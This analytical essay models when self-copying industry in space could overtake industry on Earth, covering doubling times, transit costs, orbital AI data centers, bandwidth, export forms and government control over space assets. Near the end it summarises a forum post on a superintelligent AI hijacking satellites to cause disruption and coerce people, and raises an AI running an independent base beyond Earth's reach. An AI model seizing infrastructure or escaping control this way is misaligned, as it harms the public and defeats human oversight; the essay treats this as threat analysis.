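A vacuum hinders some industrial processes more than others. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* reviews reduced-gravity vacuum tests in which 69 of 70 laser welds succeeded. Chemical plants are harder to run, because any liquid or gas that leaks out is lost. A plant that circulated four tonnes of water a day and recovered 98% of it would lose 29 tonnes a year. Digging is also harder in low gravity, because a light excavator tends to push itself away from the ground. NASA has built a prototype excavator whose drums turn in opposite directions to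 cancel most of the force.

Repairs could slow growth more than any of these problems. A base that would double in 1.4 years if nothing broke would take 2.3 years if a fifth of its equipment wore out annually. Lunar dust is abrasive, and a broken machine may have to wait for a part from Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that a base with 20 copies of a machine that lasts 30 years on average would need eight spares to be about 99% sure of getting through five years without deliveries. If the base could repair or replace broken machines locally within five weeks, it would need only one spare.

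Robots already change batteries on the outside of the International Space Station, and in a test on the ground three robots assembled a structure about a metre across in roughly 100 hours. But nobody has shown that a group of robots in space can keep one another working. After technical problems, delays and rising costs, NASA cancelled a mission to service a satellite that wasn't designed to be serviced.

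### Faster or slower than the ground

With the same technology, industry off Earth would probably double more slowly than industry on Earth, at least at first. Binder's automated economy would grow by 150% a year if energy were free. If lunar machines had to be 2.5 times as heavy for the same output, as Metzger and colleagues assume for the first ones built locally, growth would fall to about 60% a year and doubling would take 14 months. An economy on Earth that runs on today's solar panels would take slightly longer, 17 months, but one that burns fossil fuels would grow twice as fast as the lunar one. If better solar panels made energy nearly free on Earth too, industry there would double in under six months. These figures leave out transport, missing elements and extra repairs, which would slow growth in space further.

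The gap should narrow as the base learns to make better alloys and produces more of its own parts. A mature industry in full sunlight might eventually double as fast as industry on Earth, or slightly faster if it saved a lot on batteries and power lines. But if Earth's industry doubled every year for a decade, industry in space would have to double more than 2.6 times as often to overtake it, and none of its physical advantages seems large enough for that. Only permits and other delays on Earth could plausibly create such a large difference in growth.

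The simulations that suggest industry in space could double very quickly mostly leave out expensive equipment. The Mercury model, for instance, reaches a doubling time of twelve days partly because it assumes that factories have no mass.

Metzger accepts that robot industry would be easier and cheaper to start on Earth. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), he argues for space because he thinks industry on Earth can't grow even tenfold, while the solar system has billions of times more resources. The limit set by heat would probably allow more growth on Earth than he expects, but the case for space still depends on how long growth can continue there rather than how fast.

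## How takeoff speed changes the date and the winner

The date when industrial capacity in space exceeds capacity on Earth depends on how fast each grows, how long Earth's can keep growing, and how much equipment space starts with. Faster growth brings that date closer, but it also gives whoever leads on Earth more opportunity to win before then.

### A simple model of the crossover

The model here is plain arithmetic for comparing cases, not anyone's published forecast. Industry on Earth starts at 20 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use, and doubles every D_g years until it reaches a ceiling, K. Self-copying industry in space starts at S₀ and doubles every D_s years without limit. If space catches up after Earth has stopped growing, the crossover comes after

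t = D_s × log₂(K / S₀)

years. If space catches up while Earth is still growing, it comes after

t = log₂(20 terawatts / S₀) / (1/D_s − 1/D_g)

In the base case, industry in space starts with 1 gigawatt, about three times the solar capacity now in orbit. Earth's ceiling is 6 petawatts, which is what Binder's plastic solar film would supply if it covered all the world's land. Industry doubles every year on Earth and every six months in space. These growth rates favor space, because its physical advantages alone probably couldn't make industry there grow twice as fast.

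Industry on Earth reaches its ceiling after 8.2 years. By then industry in space has grown 90,000-fold, to 90 terawatts, but that is still only 1.5% of Earth's capacity. It catches up after 11.3 years, and only because industry on Earth has stopped growing. To overtake before Earth reached its ceiling, industry in space would have to double more than 2.7 times as often as industry on Earth, rather than twice as often.

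| Case | Earth reaches its ceiling | Space overtakes Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8.2 years | 11.3 years |
| Both double every year | 8.2 years | 22.5 years |
| Both double every month | 8.2 months | 22.5 months |
| Political ceiling of 100 terawatts, otherwise as base case | 2.3 years | 8.3 years |
| Political ceiling of 100 terawatts, both double every year | 2.3 years | 16.6 years |
| Earth sends 60 terawatts of equipment on reaching its ceiling, otherwise as base case | 8.2 years | 11.6 years |
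| Earth sends 60 terawatts of equipment, both double every year | 8.2 years | 14.9 years |
| Earth sends 60 terawatts of equipment, both double every month | 8.2 months | 14.9 months |

### Why the ceiling and the seed matter most

Earth's own doubling time doesn't appear in the first formula. If space overtakes only after Earth has stopped growing, the date is the same whether Earth took eight years or eight months to reach its ceiling. That ceiling and the initial equipment in space, or seed, determine how many times industry in space has to double, and the doubling time in space converts that number into years. Growing from 1 gigawatt to 6 petawatts takes 22.5 doublings, or about six fewer if politics caps Earth's industry at 100 terawatts.

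A full-grown economy on Earth could send a much larger seed to space. If it sent 1% of its capacity, that would be 60 terawatts, three times as much power as the whole world uses today, and industry in space would need only 6.6 doublings to catch up. In the base case, the crossover would come only three and a half months later than if a 1-gigawatt seed had been growing in space from the start. If both kinds of industry doubled every year, waiting for the larger seed would make the crossover come more than seven years earlier.

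Sending that much equipment would take time. At 100 watts per kilogram, the solar panels alone would weigh 600 million tonnes and fill 4 million Starships. Forethought's fast scenario has 10,000 launches a year. Even if that rate had grown in step with the economy to 3 million a year, launching the panels would take 16 months.

The model also assumes that doubling times stay constant. Suppose instead that the doubling times on Earth and in space both start at one year and halve after every three doublings, as Forethought's cost trends suggest, but never fall below the 16 days that Binder calculates for solar film. Earth would reach its ceiling after about five years, and space would overtake it a year later. This assumes that technology keeps improving at the same pace after growth on Earth stops, even though most of the factories whose expansion drove the improvement would have stopped expanding.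 If improvement ended with growth on Earth, space would keep doubling every three months and overtake Earth after 8.6 years.

A slow start could matter just as much. Suppose Earth's industry took 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second, as in Binder's estimate for American electricity, while a seed in space doubled every six months from the first day. Space would overtake Earth after 9.7 years, before Earth reached its ceiling. But Earth's few machinery factories would also have to build the seed. If they finished it only after Earth's first two doublings, 6.6 years in, space would overtake Earth after 17.9 years instead.

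### The cost of a journey

A machine on its way to an asteroid makes nothing. If it would have been copying itself at home, a journey of length L costs its owner a factor of

2^(L / D_g)

in lost growth. The table shows how much larger its descendants on Earth would have become during the trip.

| Time in transit | Earth doubles every two years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, about the time to reach the Moon | 1.003 | 1.006 | 1.07 |
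| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4,096 |

A six-month delay hardly matters to a slow-growing economy, but a very fast-growing one would forgo so much growth that it would lose almost all the value of what it sent. Assembly, testing and waiting for a launch add to the delay, so even a three-day trip to the Moon could mean losing much more than three days of growth. The Moon's shorter trip makes it a far better destination than the asteroid belt during a fast takeoff, despite its shortage of carbon and nitrogen.

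A base that can copy itself completely faces the shipping delay from Earth only once, while one that imports its chips faces it with every shipment and has to order them well in advance. If the base doubled in size every month and deliveries took a year, the chips would have to leave Earth when the base was 1/4,096 of its size when they arrived.

The owner of factories on Earth also has little reason to send machines to space early. If industry doubles equally fast in both places, one gigawatt of machines would grow to 300 gigawatts by the time industry on Earth reached its ceiling, whether the machines went to space at the start or stayed on Earth. If they stayed, they could do useful work on Earth in the meantime. The journey would delay their growth equally whenever they left, as long as they left before growth on Earth stopped. The owner gains from sending them early only if industry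 doubles faster in space.

### Hanson's crowded cities

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes what such a fast economy might look like. He imagines that the first human-level AI consists of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Factories could make more workers as quickly as they made other equipment, and the economy would double in less than a month. He bases this doubling time on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass today and on how much growth sped up in earlier transitions, such as the one from farming to industry. The era of ems would last a year or two.

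Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume. They would crowd together because a typical em would think 1,000 times as fast as a human, and two such ems could talk naturally in virtual reality only within 15 kilometres of each other. Moving goods across a city would seem so slow to them that they would make nearly everything locally. Hanson writes that this would end up "hugely discouraging space travel".

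A satellite 500 kilometres up would be more than 30 times too far away for such a conversation. To an em at that speed, a three-day trip to the Moon would feel like more than eight years, and a radio message would seem to take 43 minutes to get there and back. These delays are another reason to use orbital data centers for work that AIs can do separately.

He had doubts about space well before the book. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), an economics site, he predicted that people would colonise Antarctica and the oceans long before space, since both are less harsh and have plenty of sunlight and materials. The crossover model gives the same order when industry on Earth grows at least as fast as industry in space.

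Hanson's predicted growth rate has drawn more criticism than his prediction of where the growth would happen. A review published by Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that he doesn't have the extraordinary evidence it requires. Of Binder's later estimates, only the one for solar power is that fast.

Hanson's argument about distance is also weaker for self-copying machines than for cities of minds that need to talk to each other. A lunar factory needs some computing on site, but it doesn't need to be involved in all the communication on Earth. Although hardware has to make the slow journey to the Moon, radio signals carrying new AI software can get there in little more than a second.

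Even on Hanson's own assumptions, the cities might not hold all industry for long. If the economy doubles every month, it doubles 12 to 24 times in a year or two, but energy use on Earth can double only about eight times before it reaches 6 petawatts. Hanson expects ems to use very efficient computers, so output could keep growing for a while after energy use stopped growing. But the crossover in the monthly case comes at 22.5 months, near the end of his era. Space could therefore hold most industry within two years of the start of this rapid growth, even if it was unattractive for most of that time.

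### Who is ahead by then

A fast takeoff therefore makes the crossover come much sooner, but the same number of doublings on Earth still come first. Those doublings can decide which country wins there. Under Davidson's hyperbolic equation, if nobody copied its technology, a country that began with 51% of world output would have about 96% when Earth reached 6 petawatts. If a political ceiling stopped growth at 100 terawatts, that share would be only 55%.

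Fast growth also makes copying less of a threat, because a rival that takes six months to reproduce a technology falls much further behind. Even a short head start on Earth is therefore valuable, for the same reason that a long journey is such a disadvantage.

The lead might not have to be industrial. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff by how much faster physical technology improves once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view she describes, AI would become vastly superhuman within months, while the physical world changed little. AI would then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Cotra thinks a country would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if a six-month lead in AI gave it a lead of centuries in weapons. In that case, the contest could end before industry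 on Earth had doubled.

Stone's scenario, in which a weaker actor wins by starting first, depends heavily on industry growing much faster in space than on the ground. Suppose a weaker country puts a 1-gigawatt seed in space at the beginning, while the leader stays at home until Earth is full and then sends 60 terawatts. If industry doubles equally often in both places, the early starter has only 300 gigawatts when the leader starts launching, 200 times less than the leader sends. If industry in space doubles twice as often, the early starter has 90 terawatts by then, and it would double two or three more times during the 16 months the leader needs for its launches.

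A surprise win by a rival also depends on the leader doing nothing in space for eight years. A 1-gigawatt seed is 0.005% of the world's present energy use, so a country that led on Earth could send one too, as a precaution, and give up almost nothing. This is a better reason than lost growth to doubt that a rival could win by surprise.

Industry in space has a better chance if growth on Earth is slow and stops at a low ceiling. If Earth's output doubled every two years and stopped at 100 terawatts, growth would end in less than five years. The largest economy would have gained little on the others, its rivals would have had time to copy its technology, and machines sent on a six-month trip to space would forgo growth equal to only a fifth of their capacity. If voters and permits caused the slow growth on Earth, industry in space could still double every year and would overtake Earth's after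 16.6 years. That is later than in most of the fast cases, but no country would yet dominate the Earth, so what happened in space would matter more.

### Software before factories

Progress in AI software will probably speed up before factories do. Forethought says AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips, or running the factories that make more chips. Training a new AI model takes about three months, while putting a new chip design into production takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. Software work is also the easiest to automate, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff.

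Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could drive accelerating progress. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip designs, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too. These estimates are very rough and leave out regulation and conflict.

The note describes three paths. On the gradual path, improvements to AI software bring diminishing returns, so AI progress depends on building more chips and power plants, and becomes very fast only later. On the bumpy path, AI software improves rapidly by about a factor of 1,000, then slows until physical industry catches up. On the rapid path, AI software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI redesigns factories so well that industrial growth starts fast.

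The crossover model starts from different conditions on each path. On the rapid path, very capable AI would design the first self-copying factories, which makes the monthly rows of the table more plausible. This path fits Davidson's revised assumption about the single company in his Forethought essay, that its factories would start to multiply later than he had first assumed but double faster. On the gradual path, the first robots would not be superhuman engineers, and factories might double every year or two at first.

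The paths also favour different countries. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power with whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress needed new factories and power plants, influence would be more widely spread, and countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would play a larger part. So the country that led in AI at first might not be the one that filled the Earth with factories or had the most equipment to send into space.

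### A rush for oil and gas

Industry might stay on Earth even during the first years of fast physical growth. Forethought speculates that, for data centers, the pressure to grow quickly might lead companies to burn oil and gas aggressively, giving Earth a one-time boost and delaying the move to space. The incentive would be strong because Binder's automated economy grows more than twice as fast on fossil fuels as on today's solar power.

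Fossil fuels could power this growth for a while. If energy use doubled every year until it reached 6 petawatts, it would consume about 430 years' worth of today's energy supply, and the remaining coal, oil and gas would cover about 1,000 years' worth. If it doubled every month, the total would be only about 36 years' worth, because the rise would take eight months. But mines and wells couldn't expand that fast, and cheap oil would run short much earlier.

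In the crossover model, faster growth on Earth delays the crossover only if companies put off building the seed. If they spent two years building gas turbines instead of lunar factories, the crossover would come two years later.

A rush for fossil fuels could make space less attractive at first, but the emissions would partly offset this by lowering the ceiling on Earth's industry. If climate policy failed, Earth would reach Hein and Rudelle's heat limit 1.3 doublings sooner. That would bring the crossover forward by about eight months if industry in space doubled every six months.

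### When growth might begin

Forecasts of very capable AI moved sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

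Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that AI therefore sped up progress 1.7-fold. Their own model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Such a large revision in three months is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but not to rely on any exact date.

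Other forecasters disagree more. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. In a debate Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than even odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who had reviewed the arguments against explosive growth in 2023, gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

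None of these forecasts gives a date for self-copying factories. An AI researcher can improve software without doing physical work. Erdil predicts only that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly.

Suppose that self-copying industry began to grow in 2030, both on Earth and from a 1-gigawatt seed in space. Industry in space would overtake industry on Earth in late 2031 if both doubled every month, in 2041 in the base case, and in 2052 if both doubled every year. Starting in 2040 would make each date ten years later. A ten-year disagreement about when AI arrives therefore shifts the date slightly less than a disagreement about whether industry in space doubles every six months or every year.

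The seed is the least certain part of these dates because little research exists on how long AI would need to develop one. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly ever about how difficult particular technologies are. The essay proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how well they work, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. It names Binder's solar power system, which is for use on Earth, as the only public example.

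## What capacity off Earth can do for power on Earth

After a crossover, industry in space would use more power than industry on Earth, but its owner would still have to turn that power into something that affects people on Earth. Whatever a base makes can reach them in only four forms.

| What comes back | Delay | Loss on the way | What the receiver must own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Milliseconds from low orbit, minutes from elsewhere in the solar system | Very little, unless clouds or jamming block the link | A ground station, plus factories or laboratories that can use the results |
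| Goods | Days from the Moon, more than a year from the asteroid belt | The mass of heat shields and packaging | A landing site |
| Energy | The same as data | Large losses at both ends | Receiving antennas and power lines |
| Force | Minutes to days | Whatever the defender intercepts | Nothing |

Energy is a poor export from space because, as Forethought notes, orbital solar power loses its cost advantage if it is beamed to Earth. Military force is the only export that needs no cooperation from the receiver. This could mean attacking a rival's satellites or building a missile defence that makes threats from the ground less credible. Data is the easiest export to send, and computing is the only large industry whose whole product is data.

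### A gigawatt of AI labour

Suppose a company runs one gigawatt of AI chips in orbit. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to Supermicro's data sheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*. One gigawatt therefore powers about 7,700 racks, roughly one per satellite if the satellites are the size of SpaceX's AI1.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (pieces of text about four characters long) 48,000 such racks could produce with Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. The estimate depends on how much the model has to read before it writes, and AI agents read a great deal on long tasks. A gigawatt would power about a sixth as many racks, which would produce about a sixth as many tokens.

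Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into workers using software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for one of these tasks, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day of such work.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second by one gigawatt | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
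| 8,000 | 3.2 billion | 35 to 350 million |
| 25,000 | 1 billion | 10 to 100 million |
| 128,000 | 80 million | 0.9 to 9 million |

These figures apply only to work that AI can already do, and they assume that tokens from different models are worth the same. The figures could also be too low. If a workday is measured by the words a person thinks in eight hours, it is only 240,000 tokens, and the upper figures more than triple.

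In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines billions of AI researchers in orbit. The middle row of the table implies that a billion of them would need 10 to 100 gigawatts, which is less than the million satellites in SpaceX's licence could supply and at most about 0.5% of the world's present energy use. Computing in orbit could therefore affect life on Earth while industry in space still had to double at least seven times to match even today's industry on the ground.

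The effect of computing in orbit on life on Earth would depend on who can use the results. A drug design is worth little without a laboratory to test it and a factory to make it. The country with the most factories and robots on the ground would gain most from a billion AI researchers running on chips in orbit, so the chips would tend to add to an existing lead.

### How little bandwidth the results need

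At 32 bits per token, the text output in the top row of the table comes to about 100 gigabits a second, and in the bottom row to 2.6. BCG reports that radio links from satellites carry 1 to 10 gigabits a second and that laser links have passed 200. One such laser link could therefore carry all the text from the gigawatt of computing. Each satellite's share would be at most 13 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections provide.

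What the models read takes more bandwidth, up to about 800 gigabits a second if it all comes from the ground. But an agent mostly rereads its own notes and earlier work, which can stay in orbit. The owner also doesn't need every word sent down. If 10 million digital workers each sent down ten pages of finished text a day, the total would average 28 megabits a second.

Even heavy interference would leave enough bandwidth for that. According to Forethought, Iranian jamming in 2026 made Starlink terminals lose more than 80% of their data packets, and SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas. With 80% losses, a sender has to transmit each packet about five times on average, which raises the required data rate from 28 megabits a second to 140. Clouds block lasers, but an owner with several ground stations can use one under a clear sky and send the data on by cable.

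### Why the same chips would do as well on the ground

The racks in this calculation would produce the same number of tokens in Texas, where technicians could also replace any racks that failed. Putting chips in orbit adds to a country's AI labour only if it lets the country run chips that would otherwise sit idle.

For example, a country might have ten gigawatts of chips but only enough power and permits to run six on the ground. Putting the other four in orbit would raise its AI labour by two-thirds. If it could run all ten on the ground, moving four to orbit would add no AI labour.

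Permission to build data centers is already becoming harder to get. By mid-2025 local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American data center projects, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites. At Forethought's price for a data center on the grid, that amounts to between two and three gigawatts, which is small compared with the 100 gigawatts that forecasters expect by 2030. Forethought doesn't think that permits or power are stopping construction yet.

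Forethought expects AI models stored on satellites to be much harder to steal, because nobody can walk up to a satellite and copy them. That would help a leader whose main worry is that others will copy its technology, which is the hardest problem in Davidson's account of how a country could outgrow the world. But the ground stations and the factories that build the satellites would still be vulnerable to spies and hackers.

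### Which work can wait for a signal

A signal from a satellite 550 kilometres overhead arrives in about two milliseconds, or a few more if the satellite is near the horizon. A signal from the Moon takes 1.3 seconds. One sent from one astronomical unit (1 AU) away, the distance between the Earth and the Sun, takes 8.3 minutes, according to Northwestern University's *Communications System*. Collectors that share the Earth's orbit could be up to twice that far away, on the other side of the Sun.

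| Location | One-way delay | How far a drone at 100 metres a second flies before a reply | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | A few milliseconds | About a metre | Nearly everything, including conversation and control of machines |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 260 metres | Programming, analysis, design |
| 1 AU | 8.3 minutes | 100 kilometres | Long research projects, simulations, training AI models |

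Communication with the Moon may be slower than this in practice. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, a NASA laboratory study, considers one-way delays of 4 to 12 seconds for the coming lunar missions, and says these could make real-time support from the ground difficult or infeasible.

Even the longest delay in the table matters very little if the work rarely needs an answer. At 1 AU, a question and its reply take just under 17 minutes. A project that needs one answer a day spends about 1% of its time waiting, while one that needs an answer after every minute of work spends 94%. The chips can switch to another project in the meantime, but the customer still has to wait.

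*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, considers training AI models the strongest near-term use for chips in orbit, because training runs in batches and can tolerate delay. Forethought's doubts about training in orbit concern the links between satellites, not the delay in communicating with the ground. A single large station with all its chips wired together could train models even at 1 AU.

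At the other extreme, in a war on the ground, an AI in low orbit could help steer drones, but one on the Moon could only plan the campaign. An owner whose computing was mostly far from Earth would still need chips close to the fighting.

### A tonne of steel from the Moon

Goods are much harder to send back. The table compares one tonne of steel from three places, using Binder's figure of 13 megajoules per kilogram for making steel. It assumes that steel takes no more energy to make in space than on Earth, that electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour everywhere, that an electric launcher turns half its power into motion, and that a heat shield adds a quarter to the mass.

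| Where the steel comes from | Energy to make and send it | Electricity bill | Time on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated factory nearby | 13 gigajoules | $180 | A day or less |
| Moon | 23 gigajoules | $320 | 3 days |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 46 gigajoules | $630 | About 15 months |

Lunar steel looks almost affordable, but these costs exclude the mines, the furnaces and the launcher, and they assume that the base makes its own heat shields. Landing one kilogram on the Moon means launching about four from Earth, so even with launches at $100 per kilogram, delivering a 250-kilogram shield would cost $100,000. That is roughly 100 times the price of a tonne of ordinary steel. Only something like platinum, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram, could easily cover such a cost.

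The asteroid belt's main disadvantage is the 15-month journey, during which industry on Earth that doubled every year would grow 2.4-fold.

Lunar steel would heat Earth even more than steel from low orbit, because each kilogram would release about 61 megajoules as it fell. Importing a product would reduce the total heat only if making it on Earth took more energy than that, as it does for highly refined silicon. A factory near the customer would therefore be a better source of vehicles, buildings and most weapons for as long as Earth had room for it.

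### Why most output would stay in space

An owner who wanted a large industry in space would also have good reason to send almost nothing home at first. Suppose a base that reinvests all its output doubles every year, or ten times in a decade. If it exported a tenth of its output, it would double nine times and end up half as large. If it exported half, it would double five times and end up 1/32 as large.

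Binder argues that military power depends on industrial capacity, since an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones. On Earth, factories can switch from machine tools to drones when a war starts. A Moon base could too, but its drones would have to survive re-entry and land where the owner needed them. During its fastest growth, such a base could have far more industry than a rival and still contribute less to a war than a few factories near the front.

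Computing is less of a sacrifice. Sending a design to Earth takes almost no energy, and the base can use the same design itself.

If an owner could put only a share e of its capacity in space to use on Earth, the base would have to grow larger by a factor of 1/e to have the same effect as industry on the ground. That would take an extra

t = D_s × log₂(1/e)

years, where D_s is the doubling time in space. If a thousandth of the capacity were usable, the base would need ten more doublings after the crossover, or five years at one doubling every six months. The share is a guess, and it would be far higher for data than for goods. But the formula shows that even a very wasteful conversion only delays the effect, provided that nobody stops the base from growing.

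### Who controls the base

A government could well stop the owner of industry in space from using it to gain power on Earth. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) counts launchers, ground stations and mission control as parts of a space system, and all of these are on some country's territory. The chip factories and the owner's bank accounts are too, and so, for now, is the owner. A government could refuse launch licences, take over the control centre or arrest the people who give the orders.

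Governments already use such powers over AI companies. Binder mentions that the United States put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model under temporary export controls days after its release. The Outer Space Treaty leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. Forethought suggests that AI developers might exploit unclear law about computing in space, but a company that launches from American soil would have little chance of escaping American law.

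Ground stations abroad create a different dependence, on the governments that host them. China has built partnerships and tracking stations across Africa, South America and elsewhere, according to NSDPI. The stations keep China in touch with its satellites as the Earth turns, but each host government could close the station on its land. Links between satellites reduce this dependence, because satellites can relay data to one another until it reaches a station at home.

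An embargo would work slowly, since satellites and lunar machines would keep running for years. It would mainly limit growth. If a base couldn't expand without imported chips, a three-year embargo would cut its size relative to an industry on Earth that doubled every year to an eighth of what it had been. The owner could retaliate by switching off the computing it supplied, which would be a serious threat if most of the world's AI chips were in orbit, but a weak one if customers could move their work to chips on the ground.

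An independent base would have to make almost everything it uses, including chips and the machines that make them, and defend itself against anything Earth could launch. Whoever commanded it would also have to be beyond Earth's reach, which might mean people living off Earth or an AI that ran the base itself. No design described so far meets all these conditions.

Independence wouldn't by itself give the base control over anyone on Earth. *AI takeover using space assets*, a 2026 forum post, concludes that a superintelligent AI with hijacked satellites and nothing on the ground could easily cause disruption and sometimes coerce people, but could gain control only briefly and in limited areas. Most ground systems that use satellites have backups that could take over within hours or weeks, and satellites carry less than 5% of the world's communications. The post considers at most several thousand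 commercial satellites, so we can infer little from it about a much larger industry that could build its own weapons.

### Could Earth resist the owner of a Dyson swarm?

In his replies in the *3 stages* discussion, which is about that larger industry, Stone wrote that all of Earth's economic power could not compete with a Dyson swarm, so the swarm's owner would control the future. In his view, a strong economy on Earth is useful mainly for getting ahead in the race to build a swarm, or for winning so completely on Earth that nobody else can start one.

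Kokotajlo objected to treating swarms separately from the rest of the economy. He thinks the measure to track over time is each country's total economic might, wherever its factories are. On this view, a country far ahead on Earth would also have the means to build the larger swarm.

Another commenter questioned whether even a finished swarm would guarantee lasting dominance, since its owner would have to send power and data across the solar system and constantly repair radiation damage. These demands look small beside the energy available. A thousandth of a full swarm would catch 3.9 × 10²³ watts of sunlight. If its owner could apply only a millionth of that to Earth, it would still be more than 60 times the 6 petawatts that solar film on all the world's land could supply.

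Stone is therefore probably right about a swarm that is already large and can defend itself. His argument is much weaker for the years before that, when the swarm still needs chips and launches from Earth. During those years, a rival with a strong economy on Earth can cut off the swarm's supplies, destroy it or build another swarm to compete with it.

The disagreement is also partly about what the owner would win. Stone cares most about the long-term future, and he expects nearly all of its energy and material to be in space. An owner could take those without governing any part of Earth or sending anything back.
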